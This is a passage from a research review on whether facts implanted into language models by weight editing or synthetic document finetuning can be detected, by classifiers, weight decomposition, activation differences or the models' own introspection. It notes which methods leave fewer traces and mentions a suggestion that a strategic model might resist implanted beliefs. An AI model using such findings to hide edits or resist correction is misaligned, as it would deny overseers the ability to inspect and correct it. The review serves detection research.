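The missing comparison requires a model whose pretraining history is recorded. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) provides 12 such models, with up to 1 billion weights each. The models were pretrained on Wikipedia, and the text is annotated to show which people, places and other things appear in each training step, whether by full name or by a phrase such as "the team". A researcher could insert a fact into one of these models and compare it with facts that the model demonstrably learned at an early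 or late step.

Gottesman and colleagues found that the more often a fact's subject and answer occur together in the pretraining text, the harder it is to override the fact with a statement in the prompt. Whether such an edit succeeded was also related to how often the model's answer had changed during pretraining. A learned fact's history can therefore affect whether an edit succeeds, even though the model contains no record of that history.

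### Classifying facts as edited or unedited

In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked more directly whether an edited model's answer to a prompt comes from an edit or from pretraining. They edited GPT-J and GPT2-XL with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, a successor to MEND that can make many edits at once. In each setting they attempted 1,000 edits with facts from zsRE or CounterFact and kept those that also worked on a reworded prompt. They gave their classifier only the reworded prompts, because an investigator wouldn't know which prompt the editor had used.

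For each fact, the classifier used the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. It was an AdaBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, each trained with more weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong. Its training set had only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that were edits) with recall (the share of edits the classifier flagged). The first figure in each cell is for zsRE and the second for CounterFact.

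| Editor (GPT-J) | Same model | Instruction-tuned version | Instruction-tuned version, classifier trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0, 90.7 | 91.1, 92.5 | 82.7, 89.6 |
| MEMIT | 88.7, 77.9 | 79.4, 79.1 | 73.4, 76.8 |
| MEND | 81.4, 59.4 | – | – |
| MALMEN | 76.0, 62.0 | 75.9, 69.6 | 63.7, 25.9 |

Half of the test facts were edited, so a classifier that called every fact edited would score 66.7. Compared with that baseline, ROME edits are easy to recognise, while the scores for MEND and MALMEN on CounterFact indicate a weak signal at best. Using only the probabilities raised the MEND score on CounterFact to 76.5.

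The probabilities also suggest that the classifier detects unusually high confidence. ROME and MEMIT greatly raise the model's confidence in the new answer but leave its confidence in other facts much the same. MEND raises the probabilities for unedited facts as well, which makes its edits harder to detect. A classifier that relies on high confidence might also flag facts that the model learned especially well. In GPT-J, edited and unedited facts became distinguishable in the hidden states at or just after the layers that the editor had changed.

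The middle column of the table shows the more realistic test. Someone who downloads an instruction-tuned model won't have a list of its edits, but can make edits in the original model and train a classifier on those. The classifier lost 7 to 9 points on zsRE for ROME and MEMIT and otherwise did as well as before.

The classifier did worse when the test edits came from a dataset it hadn't been trained on. The loss was moderate for ROME and MEMIT, but a classifier trained on MALMEN's zsRE edits scored 25.9 on MALMEN's CounterFact edits in GPT-J and 6.8 in GPT2-XL, probably because it recognised hardly any of them. Scores also fell when each edited fact was paired with an unedited one that had the same answer, such as an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and the learned fact that Marlene Dietrich was born there. For MEMIT on zsRE, the score dropped from 88.7 to 71.3. Youssef and colleagues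 only tested classifiers on edits made by the method they were trained on, and left edits made by finetuning, which would include SDF, to later work.

Edits would also be much rarer in practice than in these balanced tests. In the best case, ROME on GPT-J with zsRE, the classifier flagged 97.4 percent of edits with a precision of 98.6 percent, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of unedited facts. If 100 facts in 100,000 were edits, it would find about 97 of them and raise about 1,400 false alarms, so only about one flagged fact in 15 would be an edit. The classifier could help an investigator shorten a list of suspicious facts, but a flag alone would be weak evidence that any one of them was an edit.

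### Recovering an edit from the weights

A classifier of this kind needs a list of facts to check. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, from the same group, tried to recover an edit from the changed weights alone, without knowing its subject, its relation or the original matrix.

Their tracing method, EditScope, learns to name the inserted object. The researchers put each edited matrix into the model in turn, always with the same five meaningless tokens as input, and trained other weights in the same layer until the model output the object inserted by that edit. The edited matrix thus replaces the text of a question as the source of information. After training on 600 edits covering 20 relations, the method named the inserted object for most new ROME edits, even for relations outside its training data.

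Their reversal method uses the fact that any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, which singular value decomposition sorts by strength:

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{T}, \qquad \tilde{W}' = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{T}$$

$W'$ is the edited matrix, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are directions, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of each piece, with the strongest first. If the rank-one piece that ROME adds is much stronger than most of what the matrix already contained, it will be among the first few pieces, and dropping the first $k$ should remove it. In GPT2-XL, the strongest piece had almost the same direction as ROME's update (cosine similarity 0.98). In Llama 3, the update was spread over several pieces.

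| Model edited with ROME | Inserted object named (familiar relations, new relations) | Original output restored | Inserted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4, 99.7 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 97.6, 94.4 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 96.5, 91.2 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2, 87.5 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

All figures are percentages, and the last two columns use the best value of $k$ for each model. After an edit made GPT2-XL place the Hellenic Army's headquarters in Glasgow, removing the 11 strongest pieces made it answer "Athens" again. Removing the strongest pieces did not undo an edit to Qwen2.5 that credited Nissan with the BMW 5 Series. Llama 3 did as well on six standard benchmark tasks after the reversal as before it.

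EditScope's results depend heavily on the editing method. It identified more than 99 percent of the objects inserted by MEND, but under 3 percent of those inserted by AlphaEdit. For MEMIT, it identified 91 percent in Qwen2.5 and 66 percent in Mistral 7B. To reverse AlphaEdit's edits, the researchers dropped 475 pieces in GPT2-XL, which restored 81 percent of the original outputs, and 2,162 in Llama 3, which restored 64 percent. They attribute AlphaEdit's results to its null-space projection, which makes the edit less prominent in the matrix. A fact inserted with AlphaEdit has no more evidence behind it than one inserted with ROME, so EditScope detects traces of particular editing methods rather than a general mark of unsupported belief.

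The claim that these methods need only the edited weights also needs some qualification. EditScope was trained on matrices with a single known edit each, which presumably came from a clean copy of the model. An investigator with such a copy could get the update directly by subtracting the original matrix from the suspicious one. The reversal method needs no training examples, but the researchers found the best value of $k$ by comparing its outputs with the original outputs, which an investigator wouldn't have. This matters little for ROME, where the results are fairly stable once $k$ reaches about 10, but much more for AlphaEdit.

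Another test in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* needs less information, but it shows only that someone has edited a matrix, not what the edit was. The researchers removed between 0 and 15 of the matrix's strongest pieces and counted how many different continuations the model produced for the same ordinary text. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. The difference was smaller in Llama 3, which averaged 1.84 with edited weights and 1.36 with unedited ones.

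### Traces of synthetic documents

SDF doesn't add one strong piece to one matrix, but it can leave a different kind of trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer:

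$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{base}}_{j,n}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the position of the token, $n$ counts the texts, "ft" marks the finetuned model and "base" the original. The texts were unrelated to the inserted facts, yet when the researchers decoded the average difference into tokens, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 were relevant to the finetuning data, depending on the model and the kind of finetuning. For a small Gemma model trained on the false cake instructions, these tokens included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "art". When the researchers added the average difference to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about a cake baking method.

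The researchers then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been finetuned for. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad purpose for 91 percent of the 33 models. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The first agent did less well on details, scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 for only 30 percent of the models. For false facts, naming the topic was enough for a score of 2, and higher scores required specific claims. The trace is therefore a better guide to the documents' topic than to which of their statements were false, and documents with correct baking instructions would probably leave a similar trace.

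Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of this trace, and sometimes all of it. Even one web text for every ten synthetic documents weakened it considerably in three small models. At two web texts per document, adding the difference to the activations had almost no effect, but some relevant tokens were still readable in Qwen3 1.7B. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of the comparison data at the smallest ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of web text and synthetic documents, the agents no longer scored above 2 on average. Slocum and colleagues used equal amounts in their main experiments, so this method would probably reveal little about those models.

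Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The researchers conclude that such traces come from finetuning on one narrow subject, where all the documents share a topic and the model can represent it all the time. Ordinary pretraining covers many subjects, so a learned fact should leave no comparable trace.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the suspicious model | What else the investigator needs |
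|---|---|---|
| Recency probe | Activations | Items whose training stage is known |
| Classifier for edited facts | Activations, next-token probabilities or both | Facts to check, and known edits by the same editor in this model or a close relative |
| Naming the inserted object | Weights | Hundreds of known edits by the same method |
| Dropping the strongest pieces | Weights | A value for $k$ |
| Activation differences | Activations | The original model |

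An ordinary user of a chat service has none of this access, although some services provide the ten highest next-token probabilities, which Youssef and colleagues found worked almost as well as the top 1,000 in most settings. For activation differences, the agent did about as well when the finetuned chat model was compared with its pretrained version, before any chat training, as when it was compared with the exact version that the editor started from.

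### Information in the model and information the model uses

All of these methods show what an outside observer can extract. Someone who decomposes a weight matrix can see its strongest components, but the model receives text as input, not its own weights, and no step in its computation checks whether an edited matrix looks unusual. An unusually high probability for "Paris" affects which word comes next, but this doesn't mean that the model treats it as a sign of an edit.

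Activations are different, because later layers take them as input and could in principle use a trace. The study of narrow finetuning tested this for the average difference by replacing the finetuned model's activations along that direction with the original model's. In all three models tested, this increased the error on the synthetic documents, which shows that the models use the direction to predict them. In two of the three, it reduced the error on ordinary web text. There is no sign that the models also use the direction to mark the documents' claims as inserted.

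Krasheninnikov and colleagues finetuned a model on two datasets in sequence, then trained it further to answer A or B when asked which stage a name came from. It was right 79.8 percent of the time on names left out of this extra training. Its later layers can therefore turn the signal for training order into an answer.

That result shows what a model can learn to do with the signal. The extra training supplied thousands of correct answers, as a researcher does when fitting a probe, and may have created the connection between the signal and the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't claim models use training order when they answer ordinary questions. They suggest that a sufficiently strategic model might be able to use it to recognise and resist implanted beliefs, but they don't test this.

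Researchers could test this by shifting a recently inserted fact's activations towards the oldest facts' end of the axis and checking whether the model then defends the fact more firmly. A probe and a specially trained model can use the signal, but the evidence so far doesn't show that an ordinary model can use it to answer a question about where a fact came from.

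## Introspection experiments: whether models notice changes to their own processing

An edited model could reveal an edit in two ways. It could infer the edit from its own answers. If it places the Space Needle in Paris but says that visitors can see Mount Rainier from the top, it can work out that something is wrong, as could anyone who read those answers. It could also introspect, which means giving a report that depends causally on the internal state it describes and that nobody could produce from the visible text alone. If an edit leaves no contradictions in the text, only introspection could reveal it, and the internal change would have to affect what the model says about itself as well as what it says about the tower.

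Most experiments on this question disturb a model's activations during a conversation rather than editing the model. Researchers then ask the model whether it notices anything and compare its answer with what they did.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced this kind of test with Anthropic's Claude models. It starts with a vector for a concept, such as bread. Lindsey recorded the activations in one layer just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words:

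$$v_c = h(c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} h(w)$$

Here $h(c)$ is the hidden state for the concept $c$, and the sum runs over $N$ other words. The subtraction removes what all the requests have in common and leaves a direction associated with bread.

In a new conversation, the prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream in the same layer:

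$$h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. In control trials the researcher uses the same prompt but adds nothing.

The model succeeds if it reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly. The order matters because the injected vector also makes the model more likely to write about the concept, such as bread. A model that had already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own words.

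Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and in the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. The production models never claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials. A "yes" from such a model is therefore strong evidence of an injection. But if half the trials contain an injection and the model notices a fifth of them, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to about 44 percent.

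Success also depended on what Lindsey injected and how the prompt was worded. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. Random vectors had to be much stronger, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. When the prompt didn't explain the experiment and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the responses suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials. A model that can detect a disturbance when told what to look for may therefore seldom mention one unprompted.

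### What counts as introspection

Three of Lindsey's four criteria for an introspective report are that it be accurate, grounded and internal. A grounded report would change if the model's internal state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but its report may not be grounded, because it may only be repeating its training. The internal criterion requires that the state influence the report without the model having to read its own output. A model that infers tampering because it keeps writing about bread doesn't meet this criterion.

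The last criterion is that the model must represent that it is in a certain state before reporting that state. Suppose a researcher makes a model tend to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" without having recognised anything. Lindsey doesn't show directly that models meet this criterion, but the yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence, because a tendency to say "bread" wouldn't by itself lead the model to answer "yes".

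Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether models consult their internal states without being asked to introspect. Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected a vector representing "bread" into the activations before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. The model seems to check its output against what it was about to say, and an injection can distort that check.

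### A push towards "yes"

A disturbance might make a model say "yes" without the model noticing anything. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions with the answer "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that repeats the experiment on 14 open-weight models, argues that counting answers can miss a shift toward "yes". It instead measures the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which is the logarithm of the odds between them. If an injection adds 3 to this difference, it multiplies the odds by about 20. That would raise a 10 percent probability of "yes" to 69 percent, but a probability of 1 in 10,000 to only 1 in 500, which is too small a change to notice by counting answers.

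On average across the 14 models, injections shifted answers to the introspection question and to factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" towards "yes" by the same amount. But the models varied a great deal. Answers to the introspection question moved much further in a small Qwen model, while answers to the factual questions moved further in an OLMo model. The best predictor of the shift was the model's answer before the injection. Confident "no" answers moved towards "yes", and when the post reversed the questions, confident "yes" answers tended to move towards "no". This suggests that injections make models less certain in general.

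The post also describes a reversed test, in which models were asked whether they detected a thought about oceans while a vector for an unrelated word, such as masquerades, was injected. They said "yes" about as often as when the injected vector was for oceans. The reversed test averages over seven layers and five injection strengths, so it could hide an effect confined to a few settings. Still, the results suggest that a "yes" alone is poor evidence of introspection in these models.

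*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a general push towards "yes" entirely explained the apparent success of Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no questions. But the same model could identify which of ten sentences the researchers had disturbed with an injection up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance, and a push towards "yes" can't help with that choice. It could also tell which of two injections was stronger 83 percent of the time. The model could do both only when the injection was in an early layer.

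### Detection that the last layers hide

A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and removed them before asking about the injection. They had fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so the injection could affect the answer only through the cache in which transformers keep the attention keys and values of earlier tokens.

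When the prompt gave no further explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. A tester would need to sample many thousands of ordinary replies to see the difference. When the prompt also explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's study, the probability rose to 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

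Under the logit lens, the signal appeared around layer 48 of 64 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent after an injection. The signal then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

The injections hardly affected answers to factual questions with obvious answers, but they shifted answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with 39.1 for the introspection question. Uncertainty may therefore explain part of the effect on the introspection question. However, the model could also partly identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected by choosing a number from a shuffled list. With the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. It identified programming almost every time but never identified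 cats or bread.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the suppression. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found "gate" features that make "no" the default answer to the detection question. An injection activates features in earlier layers that switch these gates off. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. Chat training may therefore teach models to deny having unusual internal states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider this a plausible counterpart to what they saw in Qwen, but haven't tested whether the same features cause it.

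Chat training also seems to make reliable detection possible. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B at different stages of its training. After finetuning on example answers, the model claimed to detect an injection 11.5 percentage points more often when there was none than when there was one. After preference training, in which it learned to favour the better of two answers, it claimed detection 9.8 points more often when there was an injection than when there wasn't.

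### Noticing a change without naming it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect only that something is unusual, which would be of limited use to someone looking for an edited fact. They injected 821 concepts into two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and excluded incoherent replies when calculating rates. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed detection in 3.6 to 53.9 percent of trials, but it both claimed detection and named the right concept in only 1.3 to 13.9 percent. Neither model claimed detection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

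Qwen's wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of the 4,733, 74.8 percent were "apple", and the remaining guesses also tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts. If the model had partial access to the content, one would expect it to guess related concepts, such as "law" for "justice".

Lederman and Mahowald also made the model reply "Bread." instead of "Ok." before the question, which gave it a visible clue. In Qwen, this increased correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Naming gained more than detection in every layer they compared, so the two abilities seem to be partly separate. Macar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, because naming in Gemma relied mostly on later layers than detection did.

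A model may be able to name an injected concept without introspection, because an active vector makes its own word more likely. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested two language models with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from one token to the next. The evaluator began the answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model only had to supply the word for the concept. The injected concept was the most likely next word in 49 of 101 cases for one model and 93 of 99 for the other.

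The detection signal in Qwen3-235B wasn't very specific either. In many layers, an injection made the model say "yes" just as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether another model had received one as when they asked about the model itself. They therefore concentrated on layers where this didn't happen. Even there, at one setting, the model claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it said "yes" when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the detection rate, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the model detects something.

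### Disturbed activations and strange text

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish a disturbance inside them from odd text in the prompt. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing any activations. When asked to choose between an injected thought and no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected injections and seldom raised false alarms, but they also classified the obsession prompts as injections.

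The researchers then added "text manipulation" as a third option. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose "injection", while Gemma mostly chose "no intervention". Qwen 2.5 72B hardly reported anything in either version. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anomalies of any kind.

A model can't pass the injection test just by reading the prompt, since the text is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass another test, called "biofeedback", that way. In this test, researchers divide sentences into two groups according to some property of the model's activations, show the model labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict such labels about as well as the model, using only the vectors that represent the words before the first layer.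 When they made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of a sentence no longer indicated its label, the models' scores fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

Their broader objection is that a model can use an internal state without monitoring it. A model that classifies a film review as positive reads its own activations to do so, but nobody calls that introspection. They want evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's own computation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker criterion. It counts detecting an anomaly as introspective if the model's report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it.

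An anomaly detector would be useful for finding edits even if it fell short of introspection in the strong sense. But it would have to respond to edits and not to strange questions, and the models that Singh and colleagues tested couldn't make a similar distinction.

### Information present and information reported

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most negative result. Ferrara tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, altering the residual stream, single attention heads or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Ferrara then asked the models whether their computation had changed, and asked the same questions in "sham" trials that changed nothing.

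The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random intervention trial gets a higher detection score than a random sham trial, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. The study includes more than 78,000 measurements, and the models scored 0.5007 over the 11,216 paired trials used for the main result. This is strong evidence that any average effect in these models with these interventions is very small.

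Linear probes nevertheless detected the intervention in two of the models, with 95.8 and 75 percent accuracy, so the information was in the activations. A model that Ferrara finetuned for the task classified all 100 intervention trials and all 100 sham trials correctly, so it was possible to pass the test. *Steering Awareness* (2025) also trained a model to detect injections, and Singh and colleagues report that it detected 95.5 percent of them with no false positives. However, the training may have created the ability, as with the model trained to report training stages.

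One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every scorable trial, so its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance. The confidence it expressed in that answer tended to be lower after an intervention, which gave a higher AUROC of 0.647. This drop may reflect only the general loss of certainty described in *Introspection or entropy?*, without any recognition that something had changed.

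*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 3 32B's own answers with a probe's at different stages of training. The model read nine numbered sentences, one of them with disturbed activations, and had to say which sentence was disturbed. The probe did the same task using the activations at the point where the model would write its answer.

| Checkpoint and layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
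|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens, layer 0 | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model, layer 0 | 99.1 | 89.6 |
| Released base model, layer 6 | 83.1 | 37.7 |

The figures are percentages, and chance is 11.1%. Early in training, the model had the information but couldn't report it. It later learned to report it without any chat training, but success depended heavily on where the injection entered. If Rubin and colleagues had tested only layer 6, they would have concluded that the model was much less able to do this.

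Locating a disturbance may also be easier than it looks. The same probe was right 37.2 percent of the time on a model with random weights. Attention carries traces of a disturbed sentence to later tokens even in an untrained network. A trained model could learn to use these traces without having general access to its own computation. Rubin and colleagues also point out that they haven't shown that the model's answers rely on the features the probe uses.

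### Why the findings differ

Several models were tested in more than one study or condition, which helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of the test.

| Model | More favourable result | Less favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Locates the disturbed sentence up to 88% of the time (Hahami and colleagues) | Names a disturbed position in 87% of undisturbed trials with shuffled digit labels (Zou and colleagues) |
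| Qwen2.5 72B | 79–94% accuracy on yes-or-no questions after reading any background document (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 55% without a document (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues); hardly ever reports an injection (Singh and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% accuracy without a document (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 37.9% after reading that introspection is possible (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) |
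| Gemma 3 27B | Detects injections with no false alarms (Macar and colleagues) | Doesn't separate them from strange prompts (Singh and colleagues) |

The accuracy figures from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues average the success rates with and without an injection, so chance is 50 percent. An explanation that helped Qwen2.5-Coder made Llama 3.3 do worse than chance, so results from a single prompt cannot establish what a model can detect.

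The form of the question matters just as much, because yes-or-no answers are the most vulnerable to a general push toward one answer, and the injected vector alone can lead a model to name the concept. Asking where the disturbance is avoids both problems. Zou and colleagues combined this with a "none" option and scored only the first token of the answer, so that the model couldn't infer the injection from its own text. Across six ways of labelling ten positions, three small models chose the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials with an injection on average, and answered "none" in 63 to 89 percent of trials without one.

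The researchers also found two groups of attention heads that affect these answers. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to another position, the model most often reported that one. This result is better evidence of grounding than an accuracy score because it shows part of how the disturbance leads to the answer.

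Results also depend on the kind of disturbance. In Zou and colleagues' test, the models scored below chance when the disturbance was a random direction as large as the concept vectors. But Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* that most of their models answered "yes" more often as the researchers added more noise or set more activations to zero. At the highest noise level, most answered "yes" at least 95.9 percent of the time, compared with at most 12.6 percent without a disturbance. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well. So Ferrara's null result may not extend to stronger disturbances or larger models, and Ferrara leaves the question open for larger and closed models.

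Together, the studies suggest that some models can, under favourable conditions, report that an internal disturbance occurred or where it occurred. The evidence that models can say what the disturbance was about is much weaker. These results also predate the current frontier models. The newest models Lindsey tested were Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the later studies used open-weight models, whose activations outside researchers can change.

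### Passing disturbances and lasting edits

Edits may be harder for a model to notice than injections. An injection temporarily disturbs a network's activations but leaves its weights unchanged. Lindsey suggests that models might notice it through a mechanism that responds when activations deviate from what the network would expect from the context. A weight edit is present whenever the edited model runs, so those expectations come from the same altered weights, and the model has no earlier version of itself to compare with.

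In Lindsey's forced-answer experiment, the model's replies described the word "bread" as unintended until the researcher added a representation of bread to its earlier activations. After that, the replies described the word as intended. An edit that makes the model predict "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up would have the same effect, so checking the answer against the model's own intention would find no mismatch.

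This argument still needs testing, because none of these injection experiments involved a real edit. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came closest when they falsely told Qwen2.5-Coder that they had finetuned its weights. With the explanatory document, the model's accuracy was 84 percent when they gave this false description and 70 percent when they described the injection correctly. The model apparently can't tell which kind of change it is reporting, but the result doesn't show that it would notice a change to its weights.

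The argument is weaker for mechanistic edits than it first appears. A model doesn't remember its activations from earlier conversations, so it can't notice an injection by comparing them with its current ones. Its standard for what is normal must therefore be in its weights, and ROME changes only one weight matrix. When the model reads the Space Needle's name, the output of that matrix changes by $v_* - Wk_*$, the difference between the new value and the old one. Adding this vector to the residual stream at that token would have exactly the same effect there. The later layers are unchanged and receive the same activations either way, so if they can detect the injected vector, they should also detect the edit. The edit would still be a subtler disturbance than most of those tested, because it mainly affects one token and the editor chose the vector to produce a fluent answer.

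Synthetic document finetuning fits the argument better because it can adjust many layers together. Later layers can then adapt to the activations earlier ones now produce, which leaves less of a mismatch to detect.

Models can sometimes describe what finetuning has done to them. Lindsey cites work in which models finetuned to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. This shows that changing a model's weights can change how it describes itself, but the models could describe their current behaviour without detecting that it had changed. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trained an add-on that enables a finetuned model to describe how its behaviour has changed. *Imprint Reader* (2026) and *WaXup* (2026) instead train a reader that receives the weight changes as input, which gives it the comparison between versions that an edited model lacks on its own.

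A direct test could borrow the location format by giving the model ten facts, one of them inserted, and asking which one someone had changed. Researchers would compare a ROME edit, the same vector injected temporarily, synthetic document finetuning and a sham edit. Half of the inserted facts should be true, so that the model can't succeed by picking out the falsehood, and an unedited copy should answer the same questions to show how often the text alone is enough to find the inserted fact. If the argument is right, models should locate the temporary vector more often than the ROME edit or the finetuned fact. If they locate the ROME edit just as often as the temporary vector but miss the finetuned fact, then detection depends on whether the rest of the network has adapted to the change rather than on how long the change lasts.

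## Self-reports about the origin of a fact

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model where the answer came from. If a model has been edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, an accurate reply would be that someone changed its weights. The reply "I learned it in training" wouldn't help the user, because it applies to almost every fact the model can state, including the inserted one if it was added by synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The question is useful only if the model answers differently about inserted and learned facts, and the difference depends on how the model acquired them rather than on how strange they sound.

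The most detailed experiments concern a simpler distinction between facts the model read in its prompt and facts it recalled from its weights.

### Prompt or memory

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines a model's reply when someone asks for the source of its answer. They used four open-weight models from the OLMo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and 155 simple facts on topics such as capitals, chemical symbols and authors. Each model read a one-sentence document and a question. It had to answer the question and then name its source as either "context" (the document) or "knowledge" (what it already knew). They told each model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's knowledge.

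| Document before "What is the capital of France?" | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

A model could produce these reports by rereading the document, by checking its answer against what it has learned, or by using something left over from producing the answer. To find out which, Afendulev and colleagues edited the key-value cache, the only route through which later tokens can use earlier ones. The cached vectors for "Paris" depend on the text before it, so they can be different after a sentence about France than after one about snow.

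In the first test, a model read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's cached vectors, or replaced them with those of the sentence about Ottawa, before asking where the answer came from. No report changed in any of the four models, although the models could quote the replacement document. When a model had instead answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that gave Paris as the capital never changed its report from "knowledge" to "context". So the models weren't rereading the document to decide what to report.

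In the other main experiment, the researchers left the document unchanged. They paired two runs with the same question and answer, such as "Paris" after the sentence about France and "Paris" after the sentence about snow. They copied the cached vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other, then asked for the source. Every report matched the run that the vectors came from, in all four models and in both directions. Copying from a run with the same kind of document did not change the reports. With longer documents taken from Wikipedia, 97.2 to 100 percent of reports matched the copied vectors. Since the answer was identical in both runs, the models can't have relied only on comparing it with their own knowledge.

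The information isn't stored in one fixed place. When the researchers copied only the question's vectors between runs with the Tokyo document and runs with an irrelevant one, 87 to 100 percent of reports changed in the two smaller models. In each of the two larger models, copying in one direction changed every report, but copying in the other changed only 7 or 14 percent. The weaker direction differed between these two models.

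### A direction that controls the report

In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues also looked for a simple pattern in the cached values. They averaged the values over the question or answer tokens, then took the mean difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one:

$$d = \text{mean}\left(\bar{V}^{\text{true}} - \bar{V}^{\text{irrelevant}}\right), \qquad V' = V \pm \alpha d$$

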